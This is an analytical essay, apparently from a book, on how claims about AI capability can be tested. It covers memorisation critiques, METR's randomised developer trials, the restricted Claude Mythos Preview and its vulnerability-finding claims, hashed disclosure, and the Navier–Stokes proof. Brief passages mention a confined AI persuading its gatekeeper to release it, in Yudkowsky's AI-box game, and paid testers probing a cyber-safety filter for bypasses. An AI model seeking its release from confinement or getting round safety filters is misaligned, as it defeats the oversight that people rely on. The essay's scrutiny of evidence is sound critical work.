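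Researchers can also test the charge from the model's behaviour alone if critics specify what the model relies on. If a model has memorised answers, it should fail when someone changes the details of a problem. If it follows a superficial cue, removing the cue should ruin its performance, as Pfungst showed with Clever Hans. If test questions have leaked into the training data (*contamination*), the model should do worse on new questions of equal difficulty.

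Shojaee and colleagues found a hint that models had seen problems from an American mathematics contest during training. People scored higher on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the newer problems were easier, but models scored lower. The 2025 contestants may simply have been better at mathematics, however. Random numbering of the disks and randomly generated formulas are stronger tests because they don't require comparing different years. Models passed both tests on short problems, so memorised answers cannot fully explain their success.

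Gilestro offers a shorter argument for the same conclusion. Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text came to between 4 and 15 terabytes, 30 to 100 times as much. The model cannot contain all that text, so it must have extracted general patterns from it. This rules out memorisation of the entire training text, but the model could still have memorised a few thousand popular test questions, which would take up very little space.

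### The mimicry trap

Some critics make the charge without identifying anything that could be removed or altered. Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, calls this the *mimicry trap*, a definition of real intelligence that certain beings cannot meet whatever they do. His historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston whose poems were published in 1773. Printers had doubted that an African could have written them, and eighteen prominent men signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson still dismissed the poems as "below the dignity of criticism". Gilestro stresses that he is comparing the form of the argument and not equating the moral wrongs.

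The example fits the mimicry trap less well than Gilestro suggests, because Jefferson's remark disparages the poems themselves. Someone in the trap would admit that the poems were good but deny that their quality showed anything about the poet.

Gilestro provides seven tests for recognising the trap:

| Test | Warning sign in the critic's argument |
|---|---|
| Falsifiability | The critic can name no result that would change their mind |
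| Consistency | People or animals would fail the same standard |
| Goalposts | The critic drops a test once a machine has passed it |
| Mechanism | The critic objects to how the system works without explaining why that matters |
| Exposure | Training counts against a machine, though education does not count against a person |
| Invisible absence | Something is missing that makes no observable difference |
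| Ontological precedence | The conclusion follows from what the system is, whatever it does |

"The Illusion of Thinking" passes the first test, which is the most useful one. If the models had kept solving larger towers, there would have been no collapse to report. A critic fails the test by saying that a model has no real understanding and that no performance could ever show otherwise.

Gilestro overstates the case against the contamination objection by calling it "unfalsifiable by design" and the demand for problems absent from the training data nearly impossible to meet. The randomly generated formulas meet that demand, and Gilestro's own paper describes mathematicians who checked for copying after an AI system produced apparently new solutions to five of Paul Erdős's problems. The objection becomes an immunizing move only when a critic keeps raising it without saying what check would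 be enough.

The paper also excuses failure too easily. Early chatbots often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", and Gilestro explains that models read tokens, not letters, so the mistake reveals their architecture and is not evidence against their intelligence. This explanation is plausible and easy to test, because the same model should count correctly when someone types the letters with spaces between them. But a defender who attributes every failure to architecture and every success to intelligence is counting only the evidence in the models' favor. The checklist needs an eighth test that requires believers to say what result would lower their confidence.

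Gilestro also calls arguments that show several warning signs rationalisations of a conclusion reached in advance. That is psychologizing.

### When a model reports on itself

Petruzella's *The Inconsistency Critique* (2025) describes a similar defence of the usual view that AI systems have no feelings or interests that matter morally. People argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and rely on their answers, but dismiss what they say about feelings. Petruzella thinks several "comfortable maneuvers" together protect this view from challenge, much as an immune system would, and that people withdraw their trust just where it would create obligations.

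Petruzella gives a strong reason to doubt these reports, the "credibility trap", and does not ask anyone to believe them. Developers can train a model to claim consciousness, deny it or sound unsure, so whatever the model says may only reflect its training. If so, the model would be about as likely to make the same report whether or not it was conscious, which means the report's likelihood ratio is close to 1. This also applies to denials, so a sceptic who dismisses a model's claim to have feelings can't cite another model's statement that it has none.

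The charge of inconsistency is weaker. People can look up the date of a battle, and they can check a model's stated 80% confidence by counting how often its answers at that confidence are right. They have no comparable way to check a model's report that it enjoys a problem. Petruzella finds it suspiciously convenient that people trust the first two kinds of report and not the third, but people can check only the first two, and that would be a reason to treat the third differently even if believing it created no obligations.

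### What output alone cannot settle

The sceptics' best reply to the mimicry trap is that two systems can give the same answers by different methods. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation. It would talk like an intelligent person but only look up its replies. Gilestro objects that such a table would be larger than the observable universe, so no real machine works that way. That is true, but a real machine could still combine general methods in some areas with memorised answers in others.

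Gilestro cites a 2025 study in which language models agreed with expert ratings on 85–97% of unreliable news sources, while ordinary people did no better than chance. The study described the models' success as a simulation of judgement, and Gilestro objects that this turns success into a defect. But a model could match the ratings either by assessing what a site publishes or by remembering its reputation. For well-known sites, both methods give the same answers, so the agreement cannot show which one the model used. Testing the model on sites founded after its training ended could show this, because it would have no reputation to remember.

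Sceptics are therefore right that a score does not show how the model reached its answers. They can test whether it used the method they suspect by finding a case where that method would give a different answer, or by examining the model's internal workings, as the Othello researchers did. If the rival explanations predict the same answer in every case, the remaining dispute may still matter for whether the system is conscious, but not for what it can do.

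## The METR programmer trial and the reply that the models were out of date

Apple's researchers tested models working alone on puzzles. In July 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a trial of whether AI helps experienced programmers with their ordinary work. The programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. People who thought the tools useful could reply that the programmers had used old models, unfamiliar software or poor prompts, or had worked on unusual code. Such replies are often true in a field that changes every few months, but people can repeat them after every test.

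### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Anyone can read the code of such projects and propose changes. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

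When the toss allowed AI, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers could ignore the AI if they thought it would not help. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, and AI can raise those counts without helping developers get more done. METR avoided this problem by defining each task before the toss and measuring how long it took.

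The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. In fact they took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The interval nearly includes zero, and a method that allows for differences between the 16 developers gives a somewhat wider one. The trial is therefore only moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but it is much stronger evidence against the 20% time saving they believed in, which lies far outside the interval.

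### Why feeling faster is weak evidence

On these averages, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, and the developer believed afterward that it would have taken about 149 minutes without it. Developers did each task only once, so they had to guess how long it would have taken without AI. They were much better at judging which tasks would be long, since their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

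Some developers may have mistaken ease for speed. One said that work with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Ease is a good reason to use a tool, but it is not evidence that the tool saves time.

If people report that AI saved them time about as often when it slowed them down as when it sped them up, the likelihood ratio of such a report is close to 1, so it is little evidence of a real saving. A sceptic's feeling that an afternoon with AI was a waste of time is weak evidence for the same reason. But a trial of 16 people does not justify subtracting 40 percentage points from a stranger's estimate. Anyone who wants to know their own figure can toss a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI, and record the times for a few weeks.

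Self-reported speedups have since grown. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. One likely reason for the gap is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard nobody urgently needs. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

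METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. The survey tentatively attributes this to their knowing about the earlier trial and correcting for it, possibly too much.

### Testing the excuses

Two results suggest that unfamiliar software did not cause the slowdown, though it was a reasonable explanation because only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Developers who used a similar editor with and without AI were still 24% slower with AI. The slowdown was also much the same when Becker and colleagues left out each developer's first eight tasks with AI.

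The excuse that the developers lacked skill with AI tools is harder to rule out, since there is always somebody more skilled. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as the others. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience seemed to work about 25% faster with AI, which supported the excuse. After publication, a second developer corrected their reported experience with Cursor to over 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks moved the estimated speedup for highly experienced users to roughly zero. To test the excuse properly, somebody would have to say how many hours of practice are enough and recruit developers who have them.

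The trial also did not test better prompting or more elaborate methods, such as having a model make many attempts and picking the best. A critic who blames the prompts can supply better ones for the next trial.

The excuse that the code was unusual has more support. The projects were about ten years old on average and contained more than 1.1 million lines of code. AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best, and they complained that it lacked unwritten knowledge of the project. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier trial in which 96 Google engineers completed one assigned task about 21% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues agreed that AI might save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. If this excuse is right, the trial's result still holds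 for projects like the ones it studied, but AI should help more in other settings.

The models were current when the developers used them. The developers did most of the work in February and March 2025, mainly with Claude models that were then among the best for programming. By July newer models were available, but the trial could not show how much those would help, and measuring that would require another trial. The paper warned readers of this limitation and said that AI might soon speed up even these developers.

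### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues published the trial's estimates in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they did not trust them.

| Trial | Developers | Effect of AI on time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
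| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, original developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

More developers now refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who did take part, 30–50% told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had probably made this worse by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers also ran AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

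METR concluded that the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much larger. It had asked developers what they were leaving out and proposed new designs that would avoid the problem, so it did more than blame missing data for a disappointing number. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to estimate how much the missing data might matter. It raised the overall saving from about 6% to about 20% by deliberately choosing values that favoured AI, though it could not include people who never took part.

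The second trial also bears on the excuse that the first trial's code was unusual. The new developers worked on more varied projects, some smaller and newer, where by that reasoning AI should have helped more. Their estimated time saving was smaller than the original group's, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to show that the excuse is wrong.

Some enthusiasts ignored METR's warning. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), an April blog post, criticized posts announcing that METR had now found an 18% boost in productivity. That figure came from ten developers, and its uncertainty interval included a slowdown.

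### Newer models and new ways of measuring

In another study from February 2026, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts in which seven of its staff worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff had spent. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain, partly because people use AI where they expect it to help. The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average, whereas METR's trials measured one task at a time and may therefore have missed part of the benefit. Researchers could check this by letting people work on several tasks at once.

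Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. He calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled a researcher's output, but he assumed that each line was as good as before, and others at METR disagree with him. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) gives a reason for caution. In data from 718 firms, AI assistants and agents made people more productive at coding, but not all of the gain reached the finished software. With agents, code took longer to review and more of it needed revision.

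METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research as a whole. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

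METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published on 30 November, tested how much the choice of model matters by randomly giving participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster, so nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used only one task, and because it had no group without AI, it does not show how much either model helps compared with none. But it does show that "you used the wrong model" can be a serious objection when the critic names both models.

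### Naming the model, the task, the size and the date

A newer model is usually available by the time researchers publish a trial, so somebody can say that they used the wrong one. The problem may get worse, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure. Defenders of AI, like the cold fusion researchers who blamed the palladium, have to name the right conditions before the next test.

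"The next model will fix it" should also become less convincing each time it fails. Suppose Ana thinks each new model has a 50% chance of keeping Ben's books without errors, Ben thinks the chance is 5%, and an onlooker considers the two views equally likely. If the next model succeeds, the onlooker should give Ana's view a probability of 91%. If the next four models all fail instead, the onlooker should give it 7%. Ana can still promise that the fifth will succeed, but she can't reasonably be as confident as she was about the first.

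Either side can turn its slogan into a claim that a trial could refute, as in these invented examples:

| Slogan | Refutable version |
|---|---|
| "You used the wrong model" | With Fable 5.2, experienced developers will finish two-hour tasks in their own projects at least 20% faster than without AI, in a trial that ends by June 2027 |
| "You prompted it badly" | With these written instructions, the same model will save the same developers at least 20% of their time when METR repeats the trial this spring |
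| "The next model will fix it" | A model on sale by June 2027 will make errors in fewer than 1% of Ben's invoices |
| "AI slows programmers down" | With Fable 5.2, those developers will take at least 10% longer than without AI, in a trial that ends by June 2027 |

Small effects are hard to detect. A trial as precise as METR's first would detect a true time saving of 20% about four times in five, but a saving of 5% only about once in ten. Someone who predicts that AI "helps" without saying how much could therefore dismiss almost any null result as too imprecise.

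The AI researcher Christian Szegedy (2026) used both replies in *Quo Vadis, Mathematics?* on 3 October. He wrote that sceptics who say AI can't conjecture, theorise or explain "are describing last spring's models", and that their description would no longer hold "within months". Anyone can check the first claim by giving a current model the tasks that the spring models failed. But if the second claim is right, the sceptics' description is still true of current models.

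Szegedy calls it a "static-thinking fallacy" to argue that AI will never solve the hardest problems because it can't yet. This is a fair criticism of people who say "never", but it doesn't address claims about what AI can do today. His own forecast doesn't include a specific task or a deadline. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis a month later did not confirm his forecast, because the conjecture was 167 years old and the proof gave readers very little explanation. A refutable version might be that by March 2027 a named model will explain a new proof so well that specialists who don't know who wrote the explanation will rate it as highly as a mathematician's.

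### Old failures and current systems

Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they cite an old failure as if it described current systems. On 24 July 2026 the Chinese portal Sina ran an item headlined *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), or "AI coding lowers developers' efficiency by 19%". The headline gives neither the date of the experiment nor the models used. Five months earlier, METR had said that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025. The headline is also arithmetically wrong, because taking 19% longer means getting 16% less done per hour.

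Some people repeat the old figure in good faith, because corrections often spread more slowly than surprising results. The blog post *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) recalls that the slowdown had been "all over the place", but its writer had only just come across METR's February update.

Favorable results go out of date too. Paradis and colleagues warned that the gain they measured with Google's internal tools in the summer of 2024 might not carry over to other tools or later years. The METR trial still refutes the claim that AI has always made every programmer faster, and it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. But it provides very little evidence about how fast the same developers would work with Fable 5.2.

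Sceptics' claims about current systems can be as easy to refute as a forecast that gives a date. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If a later model meets that standard on the same tasks, people should stop citing the result against current AI, even though it was correct about the six models Hong tested.

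## Claude Mythos Preview and other models outsiders could not test

Critics who are told they used the wrong model can usually buy access to the right one and repeat the test. Almost nobody could do this with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026. The company considered the model so good at finding software flaws and building attacks that exploit them that a general release would be dangerous. It first let selected organisations use the model to repair important software. This was a private demonstration, because everyone else had to judge the claim from what Anthropic and the people it had chosen published.

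### What Anthropic claimed and published

Anthropic wrote in its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. The independent developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

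Anthropic described a few of the flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and another that had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16. Developers had already fixed these, so outsiders could examine them. But *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) withheld the details of the more than 99% of flaws that still had no fix.

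The claim of thousands of serious flaws therefore rested on a small sample. Tom's Hardware pointed out that contractors had manually reviewed only 198 reports, and had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in about 90% of them. By 22 May, Anthropic had a larger sample of 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. The two samples may have differed in other ways, but the first made the model's ratings look more reliable than they were. Even at the lower rate, the 6,202 flaws that the model had rated high or critical would include nearly 3,900 serious ones, if the unreviewed ratings were as accurate as the reviewed ones.

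### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a success rate of 73% on expert-level exercises, in which a model must break into a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had completed any of these before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it estimated would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished it and averaged 16 steps.

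Ten attempts per model is a small sample. If the two models had been equally good and three of their 20 attempts had succeeded, all three successes would have been Mythos Preview's about one time in ten. A retest in May gave stronger evidence. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation, which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10. By the same calculation, six successes to none would happen by luck about once in 185 times.

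AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because its simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. In February, AISI had estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend, which could mean the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

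Many sceptics distrusted the announcement because they could not test the model. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes one who complained that "you can't evaluate it yourself" and that nobody outside knew what part people had played in finding the flaws. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic refused to release details and expected people to trust it. But he also called the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities "just not true". A reader replied that Schneier could not know this without the data he complained was missing, and missing data does justify doubting a claim but not declaring it false. Rob Wiblin, a podcaster whom critics had accused of alarmism over the model, took a more defensible position in *Have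 Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* He put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50%.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Three days after Schneier's post, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence. The review treats finding a flaw and exploiting a known flaw as separate skills because the evidence for them is different.

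Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploiting flaws into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch AI found that people who had called the two models equally good were right about an early version of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's partners had received a much stronger version. Several of the tests were also too easy to separate the two models, which both scored close to the maximum.

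This is good evidence of a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, though not all of it was independent. Much of the gain came from four sets of tests. One was AISI's simulations, one was Anthropic's own, and Anthropic had supported the development of the other two. For one of those two, anyone can download the full records of the other models' attempts, but only summary results are public for Mythos Preview.

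Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 notable organisations publicly recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. But organisations were also spending far more on looking for flaws, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same ones.

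The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, and the maintainers confirmed one, which was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. This result is consistent with older models already being good at finding flaws, but also with curl having few flaws left. A fair test would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and budget, and have reviewers judge the reports without knowing which model wrote each one.

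### What the public could test after June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave its security partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. When someone asked Fable 5 about cybersecurity, a filter passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Bloomberg's headline was *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

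The public could now check Anthropic's claims about the model's general ability. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first on its overall index, four points ahead of Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI. This made it harder to believe that Anthropic had invented its lead. But the public could not check the claim about hacking, because anyone who tried would be testing the filter or Opus 4.8. No independent evaluations of Mythos 5 were available yet, according to the same article.

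Outsiders could test the filter. Anthropic paid some to look for ways around it, and in more than 1,000 hours they found none that worked generally, though AISI made some progress towards one in a brief test. In October Anthropic let security professionals apply for three levels of access to its newest models. Many more people could then test the company's claims about hacking, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies. Because these testers are using later models, a strong result does not prove that the April model was as good as Anthropic said.

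### When the danger is the reason for secrecy

In the invoice example, Ana gave no good reason for keeping the unreleased version from Ben. Anthropic's reason for withholding Claude Mythos Preview followed from its claim about the model. If a model can find thousands of unknown flaws, publishing the flaws or the model would help criminals, so the claim implies that most people should not be able to check it. Boudry and Braeckman would call this an epistemic defence mechanism, though unlike most such mechanisms, it may also be sound policy.

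Restricting access to a model is weak evidence about whether it is dangerous. A company with a dangerous model would probably restrict it, but a company that was exaggerating might do so too, because a restriction attracts attention and prevents disappointing tests. If both would be about equally likely to restrict access, the likelihood ratio of the restriction is close to 1, and neither people who believe the warnings nor people who read them as marketing can use it as evidence.

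OpenAI had faced the same choice in February 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It said that people might use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version at first. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. If a wave of abuse would have supported the warning, the absence of one has to count somewhat against the warning, even if the delay explains part of that absence because it gave people time to prepare.

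Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* in March 2023, after months of private access to an early version of GPT-4. They argued that people could reasonably view it as an early and incomplete form of AGI. They relied mostly on examples, such as the model drawing a unicorn by writing code, and admitted that their approach was somewhat subjective and informal. Readers could not use the version the researchers had tested, and OpenAI trained the model further before releasing it. If a reader got a worse answer from the public model, the researchers could always attribute it to the difference between the two versions.

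In *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024), Patrick Altmeyer and colleagues responded to claims of this kind by warning that many such "sparks" are spurious, because people readily see human qualities in a machine. They also showed that much simpler statistical models, which nobody considers intelligent, form internal patterns that match facts about the world. This is a good argument against treating such patterns as a sign of general intelligence. It does not explain how GPT-4 performed the tasks in the Microsoft paper, and readers could have examined that only with access to the same model.

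An older case left even less to examine. In 2002 Yudkowsky twice played a confined AI and persuaded a human gatekeeper to let it out, but he kept the transcripts secret, so nobody else can judge how he did it.

### Sealed findings and delayed disclosure

To make its claim checkable later without revealing the flaws immediately, Anthropic publishes a *hash* for each flaw, a short string of characters calculated from a document describing it. Changing a single letter of the document produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the document. When Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company hasn't changed the document since publishing the hash.

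This prevents one kind of postdiction. If somebody else discovers a flaw, Anthropic can't convincingly claim it already knew unless it had published a matching hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company never removes a hash from the list and marks any finding it withdraws. Readers can therefore count the withdrawals, which a company could hide if it published only its successes.

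A hash also does not show whether a person helped the model or how much the search cost. The date beside it does not prove when Anthropic found the flaw, because the date comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the hash. Outsiders can be sure only that the hash existed by the time someone saved a copy of the page.

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 7,349 hashes. Its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% of the reviewed flaws as real. This is strong evidence that Anthropic's models find many real flaws. But the totals combine Mythos Preview with other Claude models, so they don't show how much better it is than its predecessors.

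Publishing the list also let outsiders find problems with it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the list about five months after the announcement for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported 421 fixed flaws in its summary but only 202 in its detailed list. Among flaws that both Claude and a program's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also doubted Anthropic's figure for the share of findings that were real flaws, because the list contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. That argument is weaker, because Anthropic withdraws an entry and creates a new one when it edits the details, and a real flaw can wait months for a fix. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals and explained that it had counted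 many flaws twice.

Delayed disclosure works only if the details are eventually published. Software companies usually publish a flaw 90 days after somebody finds it, or about 45 days after a fix. By May, developers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 14%. Anthropic said the number was low because most of the 90 days remained, its count probably missed some fixes, and volunteers were overwhelmed. It expected many more fixes soon. By November, developers had fixed 629 flaws, but this was only 12% of the 5,087 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic if many of those reports were recent. Anthropic could address this by publishing the share fixed among flaws it had reported at least six months earlier. If that share is also low, the time remaining was not the main reason for the low number in May.

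Chosen testers can check a claim sooner, but their findings are more credible if they are free to report failure. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview had failed its second simulation, and curl's maintainers published an unfavorable assessment. Without such cases, readers might reasonably wonder whether partners given free use of the model were reporting only good news.

### A public proof from a private model

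OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem came from a model that no outsider could use. The company announced the solution on a call with reporters on 8 September, and Stan (2026) complained in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that outsiders had not yet seen the proof. At that stage the announcement resembled the one for cold fusion, but OpenAI soon published a paper and a version of the proof in Lean. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can check the Lean version by machine.

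Anyone with a computer can check this proof, whereas repeating a cold fusion experiment requires the right palladium. It therefore makes no difference who found the proof or whether they are honest. People still have to confirm that the statement at the top matches the problem the Clay Mathematics Institute set. This kind of evidence is possible because a proof that is very hard to find can be much easier to check. The same is true of a working attack on a program, which the program's developers can run to see what happens, but they have to do so privately until they have fixed the flaw.

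The proof establishes a fact about fluid equations and demonstrates the ability of whoever produced it, but it does not show how much of the work the model did. Quanta Magazine says OpenAI's mathematicians directed the 10,000 agents, and the proof does not record their instructions. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company began the effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium Problems had been solved. Such a rumour helps because it suggests that a solution is within reach.

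No one can calculate the cost from the proof, either. OpenAI told reporters that it came to millions of dollars. Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's account that the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens on all the problems they attempted, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison calculated that the total would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which would make the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. But the agents ran on a different, unreleased model whose running costs are unknown.

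The remaining 170 billion tokens, more than half the total, went to other problems. OpenAI had tried every open Millennium Problem and a few others, and it announced one solution. To predict how the model would do on the next hard problem, readers need to know about the failures too. One success in two attempts would suggest a much higher success rate than one in ten, although the proof would be equally valid either way.

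The origin of the ideas is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had put drafts of their unpublished work into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and, by his account, got no answer. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company denied accessing their private data but at first could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. OpenAI later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. No evidence shows that they did, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data to find out.

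### Mossel's argument about refutability

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel had warned about this problem in February. *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026), which he later retitled *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that many claims that language models reason or discover new science fail Popper's standard because nobody can refute them. He gives four reasons. Outsiders can't search the training data to see whether a discovery was already there, perhaps in another language. Companies keep changing their models, so even the original researchers may not be able to repeat an experiment. Papers usually leave out the full conversation with the model, which would show how much the scientists contributed. Papers also seldom report failed attempts, or what the same people could have achieved with the same resources but no AI.

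Mossel applies this standard to work by Google DeepMind and Terence Tao, who tried an AI system, within a limited time, on 67 research problems they had chosen beforehand. He praises the choice of problems and the time limit but objects that they did not publish every prompt, every failure or the total computing cost.

Mossel's complaint is sound, but "not refutable" is too strong. An earlier publication would refute the claim that a result is new, for example, and his own examples include outsiders refuting such claims. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystal structures. Chemists without access to the model later examined the published structures and showed that many were unstable or trivial variations of known compounds. Mossel's four reasons apply mainly to the claim that a model reached a result by its own reasoning, which is much harder for outsiders to refute.

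He proposes that nobody should accept an AI discovery as scientifically valid unless the training code, the searchable training data, the model itself and the full record of prompts are public. For the Navier–Stokes theorem, these requirements are excessive, because none of the four would make the proof any more certain. For Mythos Preview, publishing the model would create the danger Anthropic warned about. But a company can meet part of the proposal without releasing a model. OpenAI could publish the instructions its mathematicians gave the agents, along with a list of every problem they tried, what each attempt cost and how it ended. It could also let an independent examiner search the training data for Buckmaster's drafts and report only whether they were there.

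## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and the charge of unfalsifiability

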